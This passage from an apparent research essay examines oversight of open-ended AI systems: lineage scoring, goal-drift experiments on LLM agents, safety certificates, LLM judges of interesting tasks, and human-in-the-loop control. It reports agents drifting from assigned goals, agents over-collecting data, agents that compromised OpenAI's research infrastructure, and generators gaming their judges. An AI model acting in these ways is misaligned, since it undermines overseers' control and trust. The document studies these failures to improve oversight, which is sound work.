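$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right],$$

where $C(a)$ is the agent's clade at the end of the search and $U(a')$ is the share of benchmark tasks that agent $a'$ solves. In words, it is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain. The system cannot observe this value during the search, so it estimates it by pooling all test results in the clade so far:

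$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 5 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. A has the better individual score, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) has passed 11 of 30 tests, while B's has passed 18 of 30. The system is therefore more likely to make its next variant from B. It chooses by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the clade's record, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wider for a clade with few tests, so a young clade still gets some chances after a weak start.

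Wang and colleagues then checked the estimates against the best average score that any descendant of each agent had reached. To avoid circular reasoning, they left out the agent's own tests and those of the branch that contained the best descendant. The table shows the correlations between the estimates and that best score on two coding benchmarks. The weighted columns give more weight to estimates based on more tests. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, also relies on benchmark scores.

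| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |

The clade estimate does best in every column, but its lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07 when all estimates count equally. The effect on the final agents is also modest. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent 53.3 per cent (32 tasks) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7 per cent (34 tasks). The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but part of that reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

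An overseer who uses this method has to wait for its results, because a new agent has no descendants and its clade score is just its own score. The estimate improves only after someone has spent resources developing the branch. The method also needs a benchmark, which a system with no fixed objective lacks. Counting the later artifacts that descend from a branch would avoid the need for a benchmark, but a branch can produce many artifacts of little value.

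The calculation also leaves out harm. The theory behind the method assumes that only the final agent's score matters, so damage during the search would count against a branch only if it lowered that score. Clade metaproductivity can therefore inform the overseer's estimates of $p$ and $V$ but not $q$. Overseers could pool violations across a clade in the same way. If its members had caused harm in 6 of 2,000 test runs, the pooled rate would be 0.003, enough to stop the branch in the example above. Ten test runs of a single agent would probably reveal no harm. Pooling would help only with harms that show up in tests and tend to be shared by related agents.

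### Forked runs and lineage records

A branch's descendants may owe their success to luck. Ecoffet and colleagues propose replicate runs, forked from a shared history with different random seeds, that could test this. Their proposal draws on experiments with evolving organisms and resembles a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that human-level intelligence would probably not arise again if the history of life were replayed. If the replicates end up in similar places, the shared history largely settled the outcome and overseers can look for its causes there, but if they end up far apart, later accidents decided it.

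An overseer could adapt this method to test a suspected stepping stone by deleting that branch from half of the replicates. If valuable artifacts appear equally often without it, the branch was probably not needed to produce them.

Such tests need many replicates when the outcomes are rare. With $p = 0.02$, an overseer needs 149 replicates for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the valuable result at least once. At a cost of 1 each, the total is more than the result is worth. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm is below 0.002, the overseer needs about 1,500 replicates with no harmful outcome, and each replicate could itself cause harm unless it ran in isolation. Information about $q$ was worth at most 0.25 for one branch in the example, so the test would be worth running only if the answer applied to thousands of similar branches.

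Forking is better suited to common outcomes, such as when half of the replicates lose a safety instruction. It also works best when the whole system runs in a simulation that overseers can copy. An agent that has been exchanging emails with people is harder to fork because overseers can't copy those people.

Lineage records require fewer resources. When an ancestor turns out to have a fault, overseers can use these records to find every descendant that may have inherited it and remove them from the archive. The records are less useful for finding causes, since a small early change can alter everything after it.

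A record of parents also misses other influences, such as a memory that two agents share or a transcript of one agent's work that another reads. Experiments with language-model agents suggest that these influences can matter.

### Goal drift in agents with a fixed goal

Researchers can measure drift more precisely when an agent has a fixed goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal through actions that "might be locally reasonable". In a team of agents, for example, a checking agent may reject correct answers because it puts its own task of admitting only answers it is certain of above the team's purpose. The filter in an open-ended system could similarly become so strict that it rejects stepping stones.

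Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test that includes a useful detour with a definite end. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its lasting goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It has instructions to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a set size. In some versions, clients and staff also send messages pressing it to keep pursuing profit.

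Arike and colleagues calculate two scores for the period after the detour. Drift through action is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a baseline run with no detour or pressure. If the agent invests 80 per cent in line with its goal in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that still consists of stocks from the profit phase.

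Agents generally drifted more after longer detours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after detours of 64 steps, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Across the models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones, so an overseer who watched only for bad actions would have underestimated the drift.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of drift. When they replaced the detour with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less. They then replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, and drift rose with the number of such examples. These results suggest that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their transcript shows, and that distance from the original instructions matters less. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not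 statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

Newer models do better on the original test but can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 during 30 steps of pressure from messages alone. When the same models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After GPT-4o mini had handled a 32-step detour, most of its successors recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the existing stocks.

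GPT-5-mini drifted less when its instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held, so some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. In a second setting, where agents ordered a queue in an emergency room, most models recovered from inherited drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier.

A single score can also hide different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates binding drift, in which the agent keeps both its goal and the object the goal concerns but loses the connection between them, from commitment drift, in which the goal disappears from later contexts. The two need different repairs. The paper also criticises evaluations that accept an agent's report that it has finished. Arike and colleagues found that their agents' stated goals did match the measured drift, but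 they could check this only because they measured drift independently.

All of these experiments depend on a known goal, and Arike and colleagues' detour also has a known end. An open-ended system has neither, but its overseers can require an agent that leaves its current task to record the detour's purpose and when it should end. They can later check whether it ended and whether anything remains from it, such as extra permissions or altered instructions. These checks reveal an extension that nobody approved, though they don't show whether the detour was valuable. The results on inherited drift are also a reason to keep transcripts and memories in the lineage record, because an agent may pick up a habit from a predecessor without any change to its code.

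### Whether safety certificates expire

Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety certificate for an open-ended system may lose its validity as the system changes. Their risk estimate, $R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$, is the harm that an observer expects from artifact $A$ on the basis of its knowledge at time $t$. Certification fails, by their definition, if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon,$$

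where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk. One artifact is acceptable and a later one is not.

But both estimates use the observer's knowledge at time $t$. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the observer currently estimates a risk of 0.6 for artifact 50 and 3 for artifact 500. The condition holds, but no certificate has expired, because the observer never had grounds to certify artifact 500. As written, the formula describes excess risk that the observer already foresees. Sheth and colleagues' parallel condition for alignment with human values has the same problem.

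For a certificate to expire, the estimate for the same artifact has to change as the observer learns more:

$$R_t(A) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(A) > \epsilon \quad\text{for some } s > t.$$

For example, the estimate for artifact 500 might be 0.6 today and 3 after the observer has seen artifact 400.

An artifact's estimated risk can rise after it passes, but it does not rise on average if the observer is perfectly calibrated and forgets nothing. Such an observer's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it may hold later, or $\mathbb{E}[R_s(A) \mid M_t] = R_t(A)$. Because harm is never negative, an artifact that passes with an estimated risk of at most $\epsilon$ has at most a one-in-ten chance of later reaching an estimate of $10\epsilon$. An overseer could allow for this by setting a stricter threshold.

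If estimates keep rising over time, the observer must be badly calibrated. For instance, it might assume that future artifacts will resemble the ones it has tested. Sheth and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they warn that artifacts judged safe at one stage may not represent later ones. Real overseers could easily make that mistake, but the definition of open-endedness does not imply that they will.

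The argument also has to connect unpredictable artifacts to unpredictable harm. Sheth and colleagues first infer from rising prediction losses that the observer assigns later artifacts a lower probability on average. This does not follow for the usual logarithmic loss. If every artifact in one period has a probability of 0.1, the average loss is 2.3. If half of the artifacts in a later period have a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.001, the average loss rises to 3.8, but the average probability also rises, to 0.25. Sheth and colleagues could easily fix this error by using the loss itself to measure unpredictability.

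Inferring harm from unpredictability is harder to justify. A system that proves theorems inside an isolated proof checker could surprise mathematicians for years while having almost no way to cause direct harm. If the harm has a maximum, the risk cannot exceed it, however little the observer can predict. Predictable behaviour can also be harmful. The agents that Cao and colleagues tested regularly collected more data than they should have.

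Unpredictability is dangerous when the observer fails to predict the features that harm depends on. Overseers can test for this by having the observer predict only those features, such as the permissions an artifact requests or the outside systems it contacts, and checking whether the predictions get worse over time. A certificate could also list the features it depends on and lapse as soon as an artifact falls outside the tested range.

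### When departing from the incentive is desirable

Ecoffet and colleagues argue from the example of human evolution that some changes in what a system pursues may deserve protection. Reason first served survival and reproduction, but people came to use it to question their own desires and build institutions with other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nearly everything of moral worth results from people going beyond evolution's incentive.

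They contrast this with the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses up the planet's resources to make paperclips, although it can understand how trivial its goal is. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that any level of ability can go with any goal, so a powerful system with a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous. The usual response is to specify the objective more carefully. In an open-ended system, however, the explicit incentive is only a guess about what will lead to good results, so there is less reason to want agents to adopt it.

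Control also limits what the system as a whole can discover. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine one society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency directs their work and restricts what they share. The first would make more discoveries but would also spread knowledge of new weapons. They do not claim to know the best arrangement between the two.

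Human evolution also led to departures such as drug addiction, and overseers still cannot use the argument to tell good departures from bad ones. The people judging human evolution are also products of it. They approve of the values they ended up with, but a species with very different values might approve of its own just as strongly.

Ecoffet and colleagues mention a possible solution. If moral realism is true, some ethical rules are objective, and capable agents might reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute moral realism. The solution would also be of little use to an overseer who had to decide about an agent before it reached those judgements.

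The emergency-room experiment by Menon and colleagues shows the problem on a small scale. The agents' assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths in the queue pressed them to treat the most seriously ill first. Critical patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. If an agent put a critical uninsured patient ahead of an insured one with a minor complaint, its drift score went up, although many people would prefer that choice. The score measures obedience to the instructions, so deciding whether the agent should have obeyed takes a separate moral judgement.

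Overseers have to judge whether a detour is productive by the ideal objective, which nobody can write out in full. People can write part of it down as limits, and overseers can stop anything that breaks them. Within those limits, overseers can let a branch that has left its goal continue while the possible harm is small and reversible, and decide later whether to adopt its aim. In the emergency room, an agent could follow its instructions and report the conflict to the staff, who could then change the rule.

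## Language models as judges of what is interesting

An open-ended system can invent far more tasks than it can attempt, so something has to choose among them before an overseer has any results to judge. Choosing by learning progress alone is not enough, because an agent can keep making progress on trivial tasks such as rearranging silverware.

Researchers have often tried to write a formula for what makes a task worthwhile, usually by rewarding novelty, diversity or surprise. Zhang and colleagues argue that such formulas keep failing because agents find ways to raise the score without doing anything worthwhile. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty may produce many solutions that look different but are all trivial.

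The OMNI system uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on huge amounts of their writing may be able to predict which tasks they would find worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues, who built OMNI, call a model used this way a "model of interestingness".

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI updates its choice of tasks at regular intervals during training:

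1. Test the agent on every task, and give each task a weight that rises with learning progress.
2. Find the task with the highest success rate that has no label yet, and label it interesting.
3. Tell the language model that the agent can do the tasks labelled interesting so far, and ask which of the remaining tasks are boring. Label those boring.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every task has a label.
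5. Multiply the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
6. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities, and draw the next training tasks accordingly.

Suppose the agent is best at collecting wood. OMNI labels "collect wood" interesting, and the language model then labels "collect 2 wood" and similar tasks boring. The next task labeled interesting might be "place table".

The probability of training on task $i$ is

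$$P(i) = \frac{w_i m_i}{\sum_j w_j m_j},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight from learning progress and $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. With 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks of equal weight, boring tasks would take up $90/105$, or 86 per cent, of training without the judge. With the judge, their share is $0.09/15.09$, or 0.6 per cent.

The judge's two possible errors have very different effects. Labelling one of the 90 boring tasks interesting wastes about 6 per cent of training. But if the judge labels one of the 15 interesting tasks boring, the agent trains on that task only about once in 14,000 draws, so it practically disappears from training unless a later update corrects the label. This is a serious weakness in an open-ended search, where the stepping stones to later progress often look unpromising.

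### Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players collect materials and make tools. They removed the game's survival elements and counted the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, each repeating an interesting task several times, and 1,023 impossible tasks, whose success rate they fixed at zero.

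BabyAI, the second test, is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Chains of up to five instructions make 1,364 tasks. The table gives the median of ten runs for each method. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time.

| Method | Crafter: tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned | Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | BabyAI: tasks learned |
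|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% | 8 |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring Crafter tasks, about 68 compared with 46 for learning progress alone, although they rarely trained on them. They probably learned to collect several pieces of wood or stone while learning to make advanced tools, which requires repeated collecting. In BabyAI, agents failed to learn most tasks under all three methods. The average success rate across the whole set was 0.75 per cent for OMNI and 0.59 per cent for learning progress.

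To find out how much a better judge would help, Zhang and colleagues built an oracle by hand. It gives full weight to the tasks they consider interesting and a weight of 0.001 to all others. OMNI performed almost as well as the oracle in both settings, and the difference was significant in only one of the statistical comparisons. Ten runs per method may be too few to detect a small difference.

The judge was GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI. Both models are long out of date, so these results are poor evidence of how well current models judge. The design of the experiments still matters, because a test of a newer judge could have the same weaknesses.

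### What counted as boring

Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring and then measured whether the language model judge steered training towards the others. OMNI's success therefore shows that the models' judgements matched the researchers' labels, which is a weaker result than showing that the models can identify what people find interesting.

The prompts also contained much of the answer. GPT-3 received three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the correct answers mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting. The boring tasks in the experiment follow the same pattern, with numbers up to 10. In BabyAI, the examples given to GPT-4 include the explanation that recombinations of known tasks are not interesting.

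In the main Crafter experiment, a simpler judge did as well as GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a program that converts each task description into a list of numbers, groups similar descriptions, and treats a task as boring if it belongs to the same group as an interesting one. There was no significant difference on any measure, so filtering out near-identical descriptions was enough for this experiment.

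GPT-3 did better than the simpler judge when the boring tasks also included compounds, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The simpler judge tended to overrate compounds, because a long description looks unlike a short one even when the agent can already do both parts. With GPT-3 as the judge, the agent learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. GPT-3's published examples contain no compounds, so this result is better evidence that it could apply the idea of a boring task to new cases.

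In a third version, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled them boring, as most people would. But the agent knew no English and had to learn each wording separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. After Zhang and colleagues explained in the prompt that the agent didn't understand language, OMNI learned 393.

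The synonyms show the difference between two easily confused meanings of "interesting": what people would find worth pursuing and what would help a particular agent learn. GPT-3's first answers were reasonable by the first meaning and wrong by the second. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem because they could compare OMNI with an oracle, which the overseer of a system with endless tasks would not have. They suggest that a judge could find such mistakes itself by looking at the agent's success rates. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their labels after analysing the different success rates for synonymous tasks.

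### Models that invent the tasks

The third setting, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had no list of tasks to judge. GPT-4 received the tasks the agent could do and those it had failed, and suggested three new ones. It also wrote a check for each new task as a sequence of states the kitchen had to pass through. For example, when the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine.

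With a stricter pass mark of 60 per cent success, OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 for learning progress alone and none for uniform sampling. But GPT-4 was told to suggest tasks of suitable difficulty, while the other two methods used randomly generated sequences of up to ten states, most of them too hard. Zhang and colleagues then tested each agent only on tasks its own method had sampled. The result shows that GPT-4 could propose tasks the agent could learn, but not how much its judgement of what is interesting contributed.

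The checks can also be looser than the tasks they are meant to test. For the potato task, GPT-4's check requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced, but it does not require the agent to hold the knife. If the simulator allowed another way to slice a potato, an agent could pass without learning the task GPT-4 described.

OMNI-EPIC, a successor from 2024, extends the method to whole environments. Language models describe a new task and write the code for its simulated world and its reward. A model then compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. This second check can catch a dull task that the generator let through, unless both models have the same blind spot.

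### Comparing models with people

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about which mathematics problems they found interesting. OMNI's experiments had included no such survey. The researchers recruited 63 people through a crowdsourcing site and gave each ten problems, most based on American school competitions. The participants thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems, usually 20 times each.

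The models predicted people's average ratings fairly well. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When Mishra and colleagues split the participants into two groups and compared their averages, it was 0.72. The best models thus did about as well as a second group of people would, although 18 problems are too few for a precise comparison. The set also included a deliberately dull problem, the sum 28 + 13, which any sensible judge would rate low.

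An average can hide disagreement, so Mishra and colleagues also compared the spread of the ratings. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points each rating would have to move to turn one set into the other. Two groups of people differed by 9.5 points. Mistral 7B, a small model, differed from people by 12.4, GPT-5 by 21.2 and o3 by 21.9. Pooling o3 with three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1, but pooling GPT-5 with o3 left it at 20.6, so pooling helps only if the models differ from one another. An open-ended system that relies on a single model to judge thousands of tasks could neglect everything that interests only a minority of people.

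Reasoning models also nearly equated difficulty with interest. Their ratings of the two had a squared correlation of at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A judge that did this would push a system towards harder problems whether or not anyone cared about them.

People and models also differed in their reasons for finding a problem interesting. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 competitors rated how much certain features, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale from unimportant to very important. Across 50 attempts, most models gave only one or two different answers about each feature.

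Open-ended systems need judges for machine-written problems, and the models were much worse at judging these. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones and showed a selection to new participants. People found the problems fairly interesting, with an average rating of about 60 for each model's problems. But the best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which was not statistically significant, and the models that had judged human-written problems well were no better than the rest. This may be because models write different kinds of problems than people do. When Mishra and colleagues mapped problems by the similarity of their text, human-written and model-written ones formed separate clusters.

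High agreement can also be misleading when almost every answer is yes. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports high agreement between people and GPT-4o on whether an image is interesting, but both rated almost every image interesting. Two judges who each answered yes at random for 95 per cent of images would agree on about 90 per cent of them. OMNI partly avoids this problem by prompting the model to judge what is interesting given what the agent can already do, which provides a basis for answering no.

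### Research taste

Some open-ended systems propose research projects, and their judges need research taste, the ability to tell which problems and methods are worth pursuing. A mistake here wastes more than an episode of a game, because each project may take days of work and computing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark on 77 per cent of its 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed on 60 per cent, while guessing would give 50. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers and may have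 been little better than chance.

The test may underrate both the researchers and Fable 5, since both might do better with more time. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site, calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 seemed to use few tokens and no web search. Still, an automated filter screening thousands of proposals would probably work under similar limits.

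Models have done better when the question has a measurable answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave a system pairs of research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The system was right 77 per cent of the time on the main test set, and it beat human experts by a large margin in a direct comparison. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, after training on such pairs, could outperform much larger ones. So *TASTE* does not show that language models cannot judge research. But both successes depend on benchmarks to determine which idea did better, and an open-ended system has no such benchmark for most of what it produces.

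Another test, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concerns whether an idea is sound enough to try. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that model judges rate unsound ideas as sound. A judge with that bias would waste resources on projects that could not work.

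Zhong and colleagues examined which projects models pick when they can choose freely. They gave agents based on six language models a library of papers published up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026 in four areas of computer science. As a baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents' choice of literature reached 26 per cent of that baseline, and their ideas reached 18 per cent. Agents agreed with people about problems and motivations far more often than about concrete methods.

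An open-ended system is supposed to find what people have missed, so a low match is not necessarily bad. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to rate the expected success of 192 papers and proposals from 0 to 100, without knowing who had written them. The 2026 papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. The gap was 15 points where a proposal and a paper shared an idea and 26 where neither had a counterpart. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

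This conclusion is tentative because the reviewers correctly identified 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-written and may have marked them down for that, and because nobody carried out the proposals to see whether they worked. Similarity to human research was also a poor guide to a model's quality. An overseer who rewarded it would have favoured Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings of the six models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but received the highest ratings, including a better score for contribution than the human papers.

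### A judge as a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs try to maximise it. Zhang and colleagues expect this to apply to any model of interestingness, and they warn that training a task generator to satisfy the judge could eventually make the judge's verdicts a poor guide to what is interesting. The risk was small in Crafter because the judge sorted a fixed list of tasks that nobody had written to be judged interesting.

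Simply selecting the highest-rated output already causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose a system writes 1,000 mathematics problems and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the winner's rating will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the judge's average. If the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's is $r$, people's rating of the winner will on average be only

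$$3.2 \times r$$

standard deviations above theirs. The best judge of human-written problems in Mishra and colleagues' experiment had a squared correlation of 0.78, so $r$ is about 0.88 and the expected human rating is 2.8 standard deviations above average. For model-written problems, the best $r$ was 0.34, which gives only 1.1. About two thirds of the winner's apparent advantage would then be the judge's error. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is the same for the highest-rated problems as for ordinary ones, which may be too optimistic.

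Training can make this worse. A generator rewarded by the judge will produce more of whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of problems that were too rare to affect the original correlation.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues train a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two research ideas will have more impact. The training pairs are papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other. They then use the judge's scores as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Matching papers by field and year controls for differences in citation counts between fields and over time. But citations also depend on fashion and the researchers' reputations, and a model trained this way might learn to add popular terms to ordinary ideas.

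It is also unclear how well citations measure taste. *TastyBench*, an early research update, asked frontier models to predict which of two papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of taste. Stepping stones in particular may gain few citations at first.

An overseer can test whether a generator is exploiting its judge by keeping a second judge that is not used in training. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's stay flat, the generator has probably learned to exploit the first. The second judge should come from a different family of models, because related models tend to make the same errors. A small panel of people would be better still. Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge with human feedback whenever its judgments are wrong.

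A judge can also become outdated without anyone exploiting it. Sheth and colleagues note that guidance that suits an open-ended system at first may stop working as the agent and its environment change. The drop in agreement on model-written problems shows how this could happen, since a system's archive contains more and more material unlike the human writing its judge learned from.

### Interesting tasks can be dangerous

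OMNI prompts a language model for tasks that are novel, diverse and worth learning, but the prompts do not mention harm. This hardly matters in a kitchen simulator. For a coding agent that can already read files, however, the model might suggest obtaining administrator access, which would be new to the agent, possible to learn and useful for many later tasks. A judge could label this task interesting and agree perfectly with human judgments, because people also find break-ins interesting.

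Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the safe use of open-ended algorithms remains an open question. They suggest using feedback from people or from other AI systems to make the judge less likely to select dangerous tasks, but they did not test either approach.

OMNI makes unwanted tasks rare but does not exclude them, so adding a question about danger to its prompt would not be enough. In the example with 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks, each boring task has a probability of about 0.007 per cent, and an agent that draws a million training tasks will attempt each of them about 66 times. These attempts are harmless when the task is collecting wood, and may even help if the judge is wrong, but for a dangerous task the multiplier has to be zero.

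## Human judgement in the loop

A language model used to judge what is interesting predicts what people would think, but people can also judge an open-ended system's output themselves. They can notice problems that no prompt covers, and they can change what the system is for. They work slowly, though, and may not understand the output.

### Where people can intervene

People can choose which artifacts reproduce, filter what enters the archive, change the incentives during a run, or stop an agent. Ecoffet and colleagues add that people can breed a system's products further after the run, much as breeders tamed foxes.

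Someone who chooses the parents closely controls the direction of the search but has to act in every generation. A filter on the archive, which Sheth and colleagues also suggest, keeps a bad artifact from having descendants but can't undo harm the artifact caused during testing. Changing an incentive takes one decision, though the effects may appear only many generations later and may not be what the designers wanted. Stopping an agent works immediately if somebody notices the problem in time.

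Stopping an activity can also move it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses AI agents in its own research, describes two interventions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that hosted its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, it restricted work with Astra, a model that showed early signs of critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Someone who stops one branch of an open-ended search should check which other branches receive the freed resources.

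### Interactive evolution

In interactive evolution, a person replaces the scoring function. The program shows a small set of candidates, such as a grid of 12 pictures, and the person picks the ones they like. The program then mixes and mutates those to make the next set, and this repeats until the person is satisfied. Nobody has to define a good picture in advance, and the person can change their mind when something unexpected appears.

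The main limit on human judgement is fatigue. *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) reports that a session typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder, an early website for breeding pictures, overcame this limit by letting users continue from one another's work. A picture of a skull took 74 generations and one of a car took 106.

Woolley and Stanley had earlier tried to recreate Picbreeder images by giving the same algorithm each image as a target, with no people involved, but it failed. They take this as a sign that people are unusually good at recognising stepping stones. But the comparison favours people, because the algorithm had to reach one particular picture, while the users could accept any picture they liked.

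For their 2014 experiment, Woolley and Stanley returned to Lehman and Stanley's mazes. The program showed a person a set of robots, each drawn as a trail through the maze. The person selected promising ones and chose one of three operations:

- **Step** made one ordinary generation of offspring.
- **Novelty** ran novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, until it had found enough new behaviours to fill the next set. It compared each robot with everything the session had produced so far.
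- **Optimize** ran a directed search for a higher score.

This combination outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four and found solutions faster than interactive evolution without the novelty option. The successful networks were simpler than those from the fully automated searches.

The people in this experiment could see each robot's trail through the maze, so they could recognise that a route leading away from the goal was promising. Overseers of open-ended systems usually lack this advantage. The result shows that human insight can correct a misleading score when people can see the whole problem, but not that people can spot stepping stones in an unfamiliar field. The experiment measured efficiency, not safety. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether similar combinations also make a search's products safer.

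### Learning what people see as different

Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search can require far too much human work, and ask which kinds of human input have the most effect for the effort. One could collect a limited number of human judgements and train a model on them to judge everything else.

MAP-Elites keeps the best artifact in each cell of a grid whose axes are features of the artifacts. Height and weight work as axes for robots, but it is much harder to name the features that make two pictures different. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding et al., 2023) therefore uses people's judgements of similarity to learn the features that measure diversity.

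To see how such judgements can produce a measure, imagine that a person looks at pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$ and says that $b$ is more like $a$ than $c$ is. A training program then looks for a function $f$ that gives each picture a set of coordinates such that

$$\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert < \lVert f(a)-f(c)\rVert.$$

After many such answers, pictures that people find similar lie close together, and the coordinates can serve as the axes of the grid. The function can then place millions of pictures that nobody has looked at.

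In experiments by Ding and colleagues, this method found more diversity than methods that learn features without human feedback, and it compared well with methods that use features designed by experts. It also made an image generator's output substantially more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) independently combined MAP-Elites with features learned from people. On a standard suite of test problems, those features matched human requirements much better than features learned from the data alone.

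A measure of similarity can show which artifacts differ but not which are worth keeping, since two poisons may differ as much as two medicines. People may also judge by appearance, even though programs that look alike can behave very differently. A function trained on early artifacts may fail on later ones, just as language models' ratings agreed less with people's on machine-written mathematics problems. An overseer would therefore have to keep collecting new judgements as the archive changed.

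### Two demands on the system

Hughes and colleagues set out two conditions for meaningful human guidance. People must understand enough of the artifacts to judge their significance, and the system must bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to their attention.

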